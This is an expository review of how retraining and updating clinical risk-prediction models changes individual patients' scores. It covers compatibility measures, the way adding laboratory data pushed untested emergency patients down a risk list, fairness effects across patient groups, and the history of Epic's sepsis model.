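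Even retraining on identical data can introduce new errors. Many training procedures start from random values and go through the cases in random order, so they produce a slightly different model each time. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of logistic regression models on the same credit data, changing only this randomness. The models were equally accurate, at about 70.5%, but their average compatibility was 94.5%, meaning that the second model got wrong about one in 18 of the cases the first had got right. Of the second model's errors, 22% were ones the first had not made. Most of the affected cases were borderline, but in a few, one of the models had been very confident, and users are most likely to have relied on confident predictions.

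This kind of instability also affects clinical models. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained models 100 times each, including models of the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack. For each patient they calculated a decision flip rate, the share of pairs of retrained models that put the patient on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. If 90 of the 100 models rate a patient as high-risk and 10 don't, they disagree in 900 of the 4,950 pairs, a flip rate of 18%. Neural networks and logistic regression often performed equally well overall, but neural networks predicted much less stable risks for individual patients, particularly near the threshold. Random variation in training alone could change a patient's predicted risk about as much as training on a different sample of patients.

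A compatibility score therefore needs a baseline. A developer whose update scores 0.94 could retrain the old model on its old data and score the retrained version too. If it also scores 0.94, the new data have caused no more new errors than random variation in training would. Clinicians may be just as surprised by the errors whatever their cause, but the developer could probably avoid some of them by training several versions of the update and choosing the most compatible.

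### Penalising new errors during training

Developers can also build compatibility into the training itself. A model learns by minimising a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it gave a patient who was readmitted a 60% chance of readmission, the penalty is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. With a 90% chance it would be 0.11. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty, which they call dissonance:

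total penalty = L + λ × D

L is the usual penalty for a patient. D equals L if the old model was right about that patient and 0 if it was wrong. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much compatibility matters. With λ = 2, the total penalty for a 60% prediction for the readmitted patient is 0.51 if the old model was wrong about her and 1.53 if it was right. Training therefore gives three times as much weight to patients whom the old model got right.

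Bansal and colleagues also tried two alternative versions of the penalty, which pushed the new model's probabilities towards the old model's, either for all patients or only for those the old model had got right. Both worked less well because the new model reproduced the old one's badly calibrated risks. Matching for all patients also led it to repeat some of the old model's mistakes.

As λ rises, compatibility improves and accuracy eventually suffers. Bansal and colleagues found that the first gains in compatibility cost little accuracy, while the last ones cost a lot. One can see why from a version of the formula used by Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*:

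total penalty = (1 − λ) × L + λ × D

Here λ runs from 0 to 1. A patient the old model got right always has full weight, and one it got wrong has a weight of 1 − λ. At λ = 1, the new model learns nothing from the patients the old one got wrong, even though an update could help those patients most.

Giving extra weight to cases the old model got right doesn't always protect a particular group. Srivastava and colleagues tested the dissonance penalty on a model that recognises objects in photographs. In the new training data, they had labelled some cars as trucks and some trucks as cars. The penalty improved overall accuracy and compatibility, but accuracy on cars and trucks often stayed below the average. If a hospital's newer records are less reliable for one group of patients, a developer who uses this penalty would still need to check the model's performance on that group separately.

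### Scores that rank patients

Backward trust compatibility requires each patient's prediction to be either right or wrong, so someone has to choose a threshold for each model. That makes sense for a sepsis alert, but less sense when staff use a score to rank patients, such as when deciding whom to see first. *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (2022) considers another such use, a list from which a care manager picks the highest-risk patients to contact. Choosing one threshold also makes less sense when the threshold varies in practice. For example, the number of patients in an emergency department can affect whom doctors admit, and surgeons differ in how much risk they accept.

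In *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023) give an example in which the old and new models both rank every patient who has the outcome above every patient who doesn't, yet backward trust compatibility is 1/2, 3/4 or 1 depending on where the developer sets the new model's threshold. In their experiments with real data, however, compatibility was very low only at extreme thresholds, where at least one of the models was inaccurate. With sensible thresholds, they could usually find an update with compatibility above 0.9.

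A more practical concern is that compatibility can be misleading when the outcome is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. The old model flags 15 of them, along with 80 patients who don't have it, so it is right about 15 + 900 = 915 patients. The hospital replaces it with a model that never flags anyone. The new model is right about 980 patients, including 900 of the 915 the old model was right about, so compatibility is 900/915, or 0.98. A useless model would look more accurate and highly compatible because most patients don't have sepsis.

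Ötles and colleagues therefore count pairs of patients, as the AUROC does. In each pair, the patient who had the outcome should have a higher score than the one who didn't.

rank-based compatibility = (pairs both models order correctly) ÷ (pairs the old model orders correctly)

Rank-based compatibility uses no threshold, and it gives patients with the outcome as much weight as those without it, because every pair contains one of each. A model that never flags anyone would score 0 if it gave all patients the same risk.

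The paper's small example has 11 patients, who form 30 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. The old model orders 26 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 26/30, or 0.87. The new model orders 28 correctly, for an AUROC of 0.93. Those 28 include 25 of the old model's 26 correct pairs, so rank-based compatibility is 25/26, or 0.96. They also include three of the four pairs that the old model had wrong. With thresholds chosen to maximise accuracy, the old model labels nine patients correctly and the new model labels eight of those nine correctly, so backward trust compatibility is 8/9, or 0.89.

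The AUROCs of the two models limit how low rank-based compatibility can go. In the example, the new model has only two pairs wrong. Even if the old model had ordered both correctly, 24 of its 26 correct pairs would survive, so the score can't be below 24/26, or 0.92. The general formula for an update that is at least as good as the old model is:

lowest possible compatibility = (old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) ÷ old AUROC

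For the two versions of eCART, with AUROCs of 0.775 and 0.834, this gives 0.609/0.775, or 0.79. A hospital that knew only the two AUROCs couldn't tell whether the new version preserved nearly all of the old one's correct orderings or reversed a fifth of them.

Ötles and colleagues also work out the compatibility expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. The new model would then order the pairs the old model ordered correctly no better than any other pairs, so compatibility would equal the new model's AUROC, or about 0.83 for eCART. Two models of the same outcome usually share many inputs, so their real compatibility is likely to be higher.

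### Compatible updates on intensive care records

Ötles and colleagues tested whether developers can make updates more compatible without making predictions worse. Using MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records, they built logistic regression models that predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. Of the 8,577 patients, they used 1,000 to build and select an old model, 5,000 for the updates and 2,577 for the final test.

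They produced updates in two ways. For the standard approach, they trained 150 candidates with the usual penalty, varying the sample of patients and some settings. For the alternative, they replaced part of the usual penalty with one for low rank-based compatibility:

total penalty = α × L + (1 − α) × (1 − smoothed compatibility)

The smoothing is necessary because a pair is either in the right order or not, and training requires a measure that shows whether a small change to the model is an improvement. Each pair counts as a fraction between 0 and 1 that rises gradually as the sicker patient's predicted risk rises relative to the other's. The researchers chose the model from each set of candidates with the best combination of AUROC and compatibility on patients set aside for that purpose, and repeated the whole procedure 40 times with different random splits.

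When the penalty and the choice of model both gave equal weight to compatibility and predictive performance, average compatibility was 0.966 with the new penalty and 0.947 with standard updates, a difference of 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035). The difference in AUROC was −0.009 (−0.030 to 0.011). Ötles and colleagues tried 121 combinations of weights, and 57 of them detectably improved compatibility without detectably lowering AUROC.

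They conclude that developers can improve compatibility without sacrificing performance. The results are consistent with that, but also with an AUROC loss of up to 0.030, which would be larger than the gain in compatibility. The standard approach already preserved about 95% of the old model's correct orderings, so there wasn't much room for improvement.

Ötles and colleagues give the old model's AUROC for one of the 40 repetitions, where it was 0.805. If it averaged about 0.8 across all 40, these averages mean that 1,000 pairs would divide roughly as follows.

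| Outcome for 1,000 pairs | Standard update | Update trained for compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right, new model right | 758 | 773 |
| Old model right, new model wrong | 42 | 27 |
| Old model wrong, new model right | 79 | 55 |
| Old model wrong, new model wrong | 121 | 145 |

The more compatible update breaks 15 fewer pairs, a reduction of about a third, but it also corrects 24 fewer, again a reduction of nearly a third. This is partly arithmetic, because the new model's AUROC is the share of pairs it keeps right plus the share it corrects. If two updates have the same AUROC, the more compatible one must correct one fewer of the old model's errors for each extra pair it keeps right.

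Siddappa and colleagues, who study updates that add laboratory data, report a measure that shows this drawback, the share of the old model's wrongly ordered pairs that the new model orders correctly. In the table, it falls from 79/200 (40%) to 55/200 (28%). An update that copied the old model would have perfect compatibility but correct none of those pairs.

### Is a preserved success worth an uncorrected error?

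Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on what clinicians have learned. In the readmission example, the doctor catches four out of five old errors, so each one the update leaves in place leads to an average of 0.2 wrong decisions. Each new error on an elderly patient leads to one. She would do better with an update that avoided one such new error, even if it left four more old ones uncorrected. If she caught only half of the old errors, a new error would do as much harm as two old ones. If she caught none, new and old errors would do equal harm, and the developer should choose the most accurate model.

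The same reasoning can be applied roughly to the intensive care experiment. The compatible update kept 24 more of the old model's wrong orderings and avoided 15 new ones, or about 1.6 kept for each one avoided. That is worthwhile if clinicians would have compensated for more than about 37% of the old model's wrong orderings and none of the new ones. A wrong ordering isn't a wrong decision, so the percentage is only a rough guide. But most clinicians, like the TREWS users, probably see too few cases to know a score's errors nearly that well.

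Compatibility matters only for errors that clinicians catch because they have learned how the old model behaves. A doctor who notices that a prediction contradicts the laboratory results can catch the error whether it is old or new, so she is no worse at catching this kind of error after an update.

All these measures are based on the assumption that users have learned how the old model behaves. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people change their beliefs about an AI's accuracy too little in response to both its successes and its failures. If clinicians do the same, they will have weaker expectations of the old model than assumed, so an incompatible update will disrupt less. But they will also be slower to abandon the expectations they do have, so each mistaken belief can do harm for longer. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

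No one has shown that a higher score means less disruption for clinicians. In the game CAJA, an update with no new errors helped players and one with many new errors hurt them, but the two updates were very different. Ötles and colleagues say that they have not studied how rank-based compatibility relates to users' mental models, and that nobody yet knows what counts as a good score. An increase from 0.947 to 0.966 might prevent several mistakes a year on a ward or make no noticeable difference. To find out, researchers would need to give clinicians updates with different scores and compare their decisions.

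The measures also leave out some of what users expect. A doctor who knows that a score overestimates risk in chronic lung disease may subtract a little. An update that corrects the overestimate counts as an improvement on every measure here, but a doctor who still subtracts will now underestimate the risk. The measures also leave out changes to the explanations a model displays. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) describes an earlier measure, by Matsuno and colleagues, of how far an update preserves these explanations, and argues that models such as decision trees need measures of their own. This omission is probably less serious, because Wang and Yin's experiments suggest that changed explanations affect trust more than whether people follow the advice.

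*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises two further objections. The first is that developers update models largely because patients and practice have changed, and a new model that must stay close to the old one may adapt less. This problem is most serious if the developer uses old records to decide which predictions the old model got right. After doctors begin prescribing a new drug, the old model may be wrong about patients it used to get right, and there is no reason to preserve those predictions. Testing both models on recent patients avoids much of the problem, because the measure then counts only what the old model still gets right.

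The other objection is that a developer may not know the right answers. TREWS users and researchers disagreed about who had sepsis, which shows how hard the right answers can be to establish. Ötles and colleagues acknowledge that treatment adds to the difficulty, because a patient whom staff saved after an alert looks like a false alarm in the records. A new model could rate such patients as safe without losing any compatibility. Using recent records solves the other problem but makes this one worse, because the old model's alerts have influenced those records most.

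Developers can usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, because retraining produces many models of similar accuracy and they can choose the most compatible one. They don't have to insist on full compatibility if that would mean losing improvements. Srivastava and colleagues accept that giving up compatibility for accuracy can be right, for instance when the new errors fall in cases that users will rarely meet and the stakes are low. If a developer reports both compatibility and the share of old errors corrected, a hospital can judge the trade-off for itself.

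### Fitting an update to its user

The score treated all patients alike, but the readmission doctor trusted the model mainly for elderly patients. Martinez and colleagues address this by giving more weight to the cases a particular user sees. In their example, a doctor who specialises in moles on the face uses a model to judge whether they are cancerous. An update raises the model's accuracy from 70% to 90% overall but lowers it to 60% for faces, so she is worse off even though almost everyone else benefits.

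Martinez, Gal and colleagues, in *Improving the Performance-Compatibility Tradeoff with Personalized Objective Functions*, set out the method in full. Each training case has a weight:

weight = (1 − λ) × (w0 + w1 × own) + λ × (w2 × right + w3 × right × own)

"Own" is 1 if the case comes from the user's history and 0 otherwise, and "right" is 1 if the old model got the case right and 0 otherwise. Setting w0 and w2 to 1 and the others to 0 gives the ordinary dissonance penalty. Setting only w1 and w3 to 1 trains the model only on the user's own cases. The researchers tried nine combinations and, for each user, chose the one that did best on some of that user's later cases, which they had kept out of training.

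They tested this on records of students answering mathematics questions, volunteers classifying galaxies, and students posting in course forums. They measured how much predictive performance a model retained across different levels of compatibility. Personalised models did better on average in all three settings, and by as much as 300% for certain users. But the method beat the ordinary penalty in only 26% of tests with the mathematics students and 16% in each of the other two settings. In the earlier paper's table of ten students, three were slightly worse off with the personalised model chosen for them.

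These experiments show that a model can fit one person's cases better, but they do not show that this preserves the person's trust. No one in them used the model's advice to make decisions, and in two of the three settings the "user" was a student whose answers or posts the model predicted. The method also assumes that a user's future cases will resemble past ones, and it needs a long history for each user. The mathematics students and galaxy volunteers had 525 records each on average, far more than most clinicians will accumulate with a sepsis alert.

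If each doctor in a hospital had a separate model, two doctors could also see different scores for the same patient. A model for each ward would avoid most such disagreements and could learn from many more cases. When Martinez and colleagues personalised models for groups instead of individuals, the improvements were smaller, possibly because each group resembled the whole population more than one person did. A ward for elderly patients is less typical of its hospital, so it might benefit more from its own model. However, a patient who moved to another ward could get a different score without any change in condition.

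## Simulated updates on hospital records

A patient's score can also change because a developer has retrained the model, even if the patient's condition has not changed. To find out how often this happens and to which patients, researchers train an old and a new model on stored hospital records and compare their scores for the same patients. They already know the outcomes, and they can repeat an update many times without putting anyone at risk.

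### Same AUROC, different patients

*Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* reports a test on the records of 1.6 million Stanford patients. On the first day of each month, a neural network estimated who would need emergency admission within 30 days. The researchers trained it ten times on the same data, varying only the randomness in training. The ten versions had almost the same AUROC, about 0.91, but their lists of the highest-risk patients differed, especially when the lists were short.

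The paper measures how similarly two models rank patients with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of patient pairs that the models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation averaged 0.93 for the emergency networks, so two versions ordered roughly 3% of pairs differently. For networks that predicted diabetes admissions it was only 0.59, so two versions ordered about 21% of pairs differently. These admissions were extremely rare, so the networks probably had too few examples to learn a consistent ranking. Logistic regression models of the same outcome ordered only about 5% of pairs differently, but had a lower AUROC (0.83 against 0.89).

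Developers can avoid much of this instability. When the researchers averaged the predictions of ten emergency networks, two such averages disagreed about only 1% of pairs, and the AUROC stayed the same. This requires training and running ten models. *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences* (Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing a series of models that change little from one retraining to the next, with some loss of predictive power.

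How much of this a clinician would notice depends on what the screen shows. Miller and Blume simulated patients whose true risks they knew and retrained models on different samples of 500. For patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, the middle 95% of a neural network's predictions spanned 49 percentage points, compared with 26 for logistic regression. With samples of 5,000, the ranges shrank to 15 and 8 points. In their heart attack data, predictions varied most for high-risk patients, who were far above the 7% treatment threshold whichever version scored them. A doctor who saw only an alert would notice no change, but one who saw percentages might wonder why a patient's risk had changed so much.

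Replacing one type of model with another can have larger effects. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five types of model to the same six inputs for 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. The AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84. One patient's predicted risk was 36% with logistic regression and 3% with a random forest. The random forest was badly calibrated, which explains part of the gap. Even among the three models with an AUROC of 0.84, another patient's predicted risk was 1.1%, 1.2% or 2.8%, which fall on both sides of the 2% threshold doctors commonly use.

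### Adding laboratory results

Any retraining changes some patients' scores, so a study of a new input has to separate the input's effect from the changes that retraining alone causes. Siddappa and colleagues did this with an emergency department model that predicts, three hours after a patient arrives, whether the visit will end in hospital admission. The old model used vital signs and triage information such as age and urgency. The researchers simulated two replacements, both trained on the same patients. One kept the old inputs, and the other added lab results and a yes-or-no input for whether the patient had any lab results.

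They used 78,475 visits to one American academic hospital and randomly split the patients into training and test sets ten times. They then repeated the main tests on 100,000 stays at a second hospital. For that hospital, they wrote down four hypotheses before training any model, and all four held. The table shows the results of using each model to list the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk of admission. "Untested" patients are those with no laboratory results after three hours.

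| | First hospital: old inputs | First hospital: laboratory results added | Second hospital: old inputs | Second hospital: laboratory results added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.767 | 0.802 | 0.768 | 0.805 |
| Listed patients who needed admission | 80.2% | 85.8% | 77.2% | 82.8% |
| All admitted patients on the list | 35.9% | 38.4% | 37.8% | 40.6% |
| Untested admitted patients on the list | 18.8% | 4.2% | 22.6% | 4.9% |

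Adding laboratory results clearly improved the list overall, but untested patients, who made up 17% of visits at the first hospital, almost disappeared from it. A typical test set there contained about 889 untested patients who went on to need admission. The model with the old inputs listed 167 of them, and the model with laboratory results listed 38. For each untested patient it dropped, the model with laboratory results added about three admitted patients who had been tested.

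The retrained model, which kept the old inputs, also did poorly for untested patients. Its list of 20% of patients included slightly fewer than 20% of the untested patients who needed admission, the share that a random list of the same length would include. The new model did far worse than chance for this group, and the fixed length of the list was not the reason. When Siddappa and colleagues used a fixed risk cut-off instead, the new model flagged more patients overall than the retrained one but only 5.8% of the untested patients who needed admission.

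### Why untested patients move

Part of the explanation is that the new model gives different weights to the old inputs. Siddappa and colleagues mainly used linear models, whose scores have this form, apart from a constant:

score = (weights × old inputs) + (weight × tested or not) + (weights × laboratory results)

For two untested patients, the second and third parts are the same, so only the weights on the old inputs can change their order. The weight on age, for example, fell from 0.55 to 0.41. Older patients were more likely to have laboratory results, so the model could get some of the information from those results that it previously got from age. Untested patients have no results to replace that information, so their scores lose it.

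Suppose one of two untested patients is a standard deviation older, and the other has a faster heart rate that adds 0.50 to the score. The age difference adds 0.55 to the older patient's score under the old weight but only 0.41 under the new one, so the update moves the younger patient above the older one.

The update reversed 5.7% of the untested pairs that the original model had ordered correctly, compared with 4.0% after ordinary retraining. It also corrected more of the wrongly ordered pairs, 14.2% against 11.1%, but the AUROC for untested patients was slightly lower, at 0.729 instead of 0.733. The extra reordering appeared only when the new data were useful. When Siddappa and colleagues added the text of X-ray reports instead, predictions didn't improve and untested pairs changed order hardly more often than after retraining.

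This reshuffling doesn't explain most of the lost places on the list. Models made of decision trees, which can apply different rules to tested and untested patients, did not reshuffle untested patients more than retraining did at the first hospital. With these models, the share of untested admitted patients on the list still fell from 20.3% to 6.0%.

The more important reason is that having no test results is itself a sign of low risk, because doctors order tests for patients they are worried about. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues found in *Hidden in plain sight* (2014) that among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, those in a severely ill category had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones. In the emergency department data, about half of the tested patients needed admission, compared with 23% of the untested.

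To separate the causes, Siddappa and colleagues built a model that was given whether each patient had laboratory results, but not the results themselves. Its list included 9.6% of the untested patients who needed admission. A model given the results, but no separate input for whether they existed, listed 11.6%. Replacing the results with random numbers had no effect. A developer therefore can't solve the problem just by removing the yes-or-no input, because patients with clearly abnormal results still move up the list past untested patients, who have no result that could raise their score.

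The lower scores were also more accurate on average. The retrained model predicted that 33.9% of untested patients would need admission, while the update predicted 26.7%, closer to the actual 22.7%. The retrained model overestimated these patients' risk by about half, and that error had kept some of them on the list.

It's therefore debatable whether the update's result was wrong. If the aim is to list as many future admissions as possible, few untested patients belong on the list, because the model can't identify which of them are seriously ill. But a patient with abnormal laboratory results already has a doctor's attention, so an alert about an untested patient may be more useful. Siddappa and colleagues note that only a study of patients receiving care could establish this.

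Admission is also an imperfect outcome because it is partly the doctor's decision. Doctors may order tests because they already expect to admit someone, so the model may partly be learning their intentions. Intensive care and death are much less affected by this problem, but fewer patients have these outcomes. At the first hospital, a list of the top 5% included 22.7% of untested patients with these outcomes after the update and 30.7% after retraining, a difference of about two people among the roughly 24 such patients per test set. At the second hospital, which had roughly 200 per test set, the share on a top-10% list fell from 38.4% to 31.2%. The effect on critically ill patients therefore seems real, but it is much smaller than the effect on admissions.

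### Remedies

Siddappa and colleagues tried several ways to keep untested patients on the list. The table shows the main results for admissions at the first hospital.

| Approach | AUROC | Untested admitted patients on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the old inputs | 0.767 | 18.8% |
| Add laboratory results | 0.802 | 4.2% |
| Add them, but keep the other weights close to the retrained model's | 0.799 | 6.4% |
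| Freeze the old model and add a term for laboratory results | 0.797 | 7.3% |
| Hide the results of 30% of tested patients during training | 0.797 | 8.4% |
| Penalise low rank-based compatibility | 0.790 | 11.3% |
| Keep the old model's scores for untested patients | 0.798 | 13.9% |
| Add laboratory results and use separate alert thresholds | 0.802 | 18.7% |

Freezing the old model kept untested patients in the same order relative to each other, but most of those who needed admission still lost their places on the list. This shows a weakness in pair-based compatibility measures. Rank-based compatibility, the share of correctly ordered pairs that stay correct, was perfect among untested patients, but a patient's place also depends on how they rank against tested patients. Penalizing low compatibility across all pairs helped more, but it reduced the AUROC and left more of the old model's errors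 uncorrected.

Separate thresholds worked because they directly set the share of the list that goes to untested patients. The hospital keeps the new scores but reserves for untested patients the share they would have had after ordinary retraining (about 6%), and fills those places with the highest-scoring among them. In a typical test set, this adds about 130 untested patients who need admission and removes about 170 tested ones. The list still includes 38.1% of all admitted patients, compared with 38.4% without the reserved places. The drop is small because the tested patients who lose their places had only just made the list. At the second hospital, separate thresholds raised the share of untested admitted patients on the list from 4.9% to 22.4%.

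Someone still has to decide how many places to reserve for untested patients. Copying the share they got from the retrained model preserves any unfairness in that share, and doesn't determine which of them get the places. At the first hospital, the list with separate thresholds included 11.7% of untested Black patients who needed admission, compared with 14.2% after retraining. Staff would also need to know about the separate thresholds, because an untested patient could be on the list while a tested patient with a higher score is not.

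### Uneven effects across patient groups

The update moved untested patients down the list in every group by race, age, sex and insurance. At the first hospital, patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, had the largest relative loss. The share of their untested admissions on the list fell from 6.3% to 0.7%. At the second hospital, Black patients had the largest relative loss, with the same measure falling from 14.9% to 1.6%. They were also the least likely to have test results after three hours (62%, against 69% of White patients). When a hospital tests one group later than others, this kind of update puts more of that group at a disadvantage.

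Updates that add no new inputs can also affect groups differently. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) studied models that identify weeks when a young person with type 1 diabetes is at high risk of severe high blood sugar. They used four datasets with 496 participants under 20, divided each dataset into six periods, and simulated repeated retraining. Models that learned from all past data, or a random sample of it, averaged an AUROC of about 0.65. Models that learned only from the latest period averaged about 0.61, roughly the same as models that were never updated.

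Each retraining flipped 0% to 7% of predictions between high and low risk. Bilionis and colleagues counted a participant's predictions as unstable if more than a fifth of them flipped. Predictions were unstable for 4.2% of older participants, compared with 1.3% of younger ones, and for 5.4% of those from lower-income households, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. Instability was also more common among girls and children of less educated caregivers, but by only about one percentage point. With 99 to 181 participants per dataset, a single child could account for a difference that small, so the evidence is stronger for age than for sex or education.

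Bilionis and colleagues also conclude that retraining only on the latest data consistently makes models less fair. Their averages support this for age, education and income, but not for sex. The share of high-risk weeks detected differed between boys and girls by 13 percentage points with the model trained on the latest data, and by 16 with the model trained on all past data.

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) simulated ten years of updates to models of death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, using 1.74 million operations on American veterans. When calibration worsened, software corrected the predicted risks without refitting the whole model. The updates returned the difference in accuracy between men and women to about its original size for readmission, but had no effect on it for pneumonia. The pneumonia updates also improved calibration more for men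 than for women, probably because men had 91% of the operations and so made up most of the data used for each correction.

The pneumonia model had become less accurate for Black patients than for White patients over the years. Updating improved its accuracy for both groups but didn't close the gap. Updates to the readmission model restored its overall accuracy, but it detected a smaller share of readmissions than the original 69%. Clinicians who trusted low scores as much as before would have been falsely reassured about a larger share of the patients who were later readmitted.

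Hospitals could check for such effects by comparing the old and new models in each group, but *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) shows that this can be misleading. Even if a model performs equally well in two groups, chance will usually produce some gap between them in a sample. Suppose the old model detects 50% of cases in both groups and the new one detects 50% in one and 55% in the other. The true gap has grown by 5 percentage points. In an audit with 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, chance would create an average gap of 2 points for the old model, so the gap would appear to have grown by only 3.

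A gap can also shrink because the model has become worse for the group it used to serve better. Ceross and Zhu therefore recommend reporting each group's results separately. Separate results would also be more useful to clinicians, who need to know whether the score still works for their older patients and can't tell that from a change in the gap.

### What a clinician would see

No clinicians took part in these simulations. The simulations show which scores change, but any effect on trust or decisions must be inferred from other kinds of evidence. Siddappa and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking clinicians how they react when a patient's risk score changes without any new measurement.

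*Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (Keoliya, Choi et al., 2025) argues that clinicians will trust a score at the bedside only if it is accurate and changes only in response to new, relevant evidence. The laboratory update would violate this in a way that staff would find hard to explain. A nurse might be used to seeing elderly patients with a fast heart rate near the top of the list soon after they arrive. After the update, the triage information on the screen would look the same, but such a patient could be missing from the list until the blood results come back and then appear near the top.

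A doctor might well not notice the patients the update missed. Compared with retraining, it dropped an untested patient who needed admission from the list in about one of every 180 visits. A doctor who saw 15 such visits per shift would encounter one of these omissions about every 12 shifts, and would have to notice that a name was missing. More of the patients on the list would turn out to need admission, so staff could reasonably conclude that the score had improved and trust it more, even though it had become less useful for untested patients.

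Whether this would lead to worse decisions depends on how staff had used the old list. If the old list, like the retrained one, included fewer than one in five of the untested patients who needed admission, staff never had good reason to think an untested patient was safe because they weren't on it. An experienced clinician may have known that, and would then lose some useful alerts but not be misled. The danger is greater for a clinician who uses the list to decide who needs tests. A patient without results would rank low, so the clinician might delay the tests, which would keep the patient's rank low. Other staff might learn to order a blood test early to get a patient they were worried about onto the list, much as some nurses using CONCERN changed their record-keeping to influence its score.

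Either habit would change the records that developers use for the next update. Most of these simulations treat the stored records as unaffected by the models under test, but HealthDay (2023) describes one by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, using 130,000 intensive care admissions, in which staff acted on predictions and hospitals introduced one model after another. The researchers found no updating method that reliably maintained performance. Retraining a model that predicted death reduced its specificity by 9% to 39%, so staff using it would see more false alarms after the update.

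## Real changes to scores in use

Unlike simulated updates, real ones involve clinicians, who have to cope with the change. The best-documented example is the change to the sepsis model from the health-record vendor Epic, because researchers have tested both the original version and its replacement.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression that recalculated each patient's score, from 0 to 100, several times an hour. Wong, Currey and colleagues note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) that health systems commonly introduce such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

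In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. ContagionLive's *Evaluation of sepsis prediction tool raises questions about proprietary tools* gives the AUROC as 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis, or 67%.

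About 6,900 stays had an alert, and 843 of those (12%) involved sepsis. In 183 of the 843, or about one in 38 of all stays with an alert, the patient had not received timely antibiotics. A doctor who came to expect that an alert would rarely be useful was therefore fairly accurate.

Epic disputed the result, telling MedCity News (2021) that the study had ignored the fine-tuning a hospital must do before using the model. But the first version had fixed coefficients, so hospitals could not retrain it. They could adjust the alert threshold, but that does not change the AUROC. The disagreement over how to define sepsis was more substantial. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan research, said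 that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise.

Wider research supports Michigan's result, though the model's performance varied between hospitals. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies of the sepsis model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A nurse who moved from a small community hospital to a cancer centre could therefore have found the same model less reliable.

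### Alerts that followed the doctor

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later explained why so many of the correct alerts were of little use. The researchers examined the first version's scores for 77,582 Michigan hospital stays between 2018 and 2020. They looked for the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which helps show how severe an infection is). In 85% of sepsis cases, such a sign came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then measured how well the model did when they counted only the predictions it made before that first sign.

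| Predictions counted | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Before clinicians had acted, the model was no better than chance. Antibiotics were among its inputs, so a doctor who prescribed them could raise the score and get an alert about a patient she was already treating. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects the model's data reflected clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis.

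That is probably only part of the reason, since there is also less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that relying on orders made the drop larger.

Clinicians often judge a score by whether it matches their own impression. The first version could have looked good to them because it tended to match doctors' conclusions after they had reached them. But a doctor who noticed when the alerts came would have learned that they gave her little new information.

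### The redesign

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it began work on a new sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022. The new version is a different type of model, built from many small decision trees. It also predicts a different outcome, sepsis under the international Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ dysfunction. STAT (2022) obtained documents in which Epic recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it.

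Local training should make the model fit a hospital's patients better, but it also means that hospitals with "version 2" don't all have the same model. Wong and colleagues found the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each of four health systems. It was 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. For the first version, Epic had recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8, so a score of 20 was well above it. With version 2, the same score could be a serious warning in one hospital and unremarkable in another.

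The new version also gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and Epic advises leaving those scores out of evaluations. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria during that hour without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. One sentence of training could warn emergency nurses at Michigan not to take a low score soon after arrival as reassurance.

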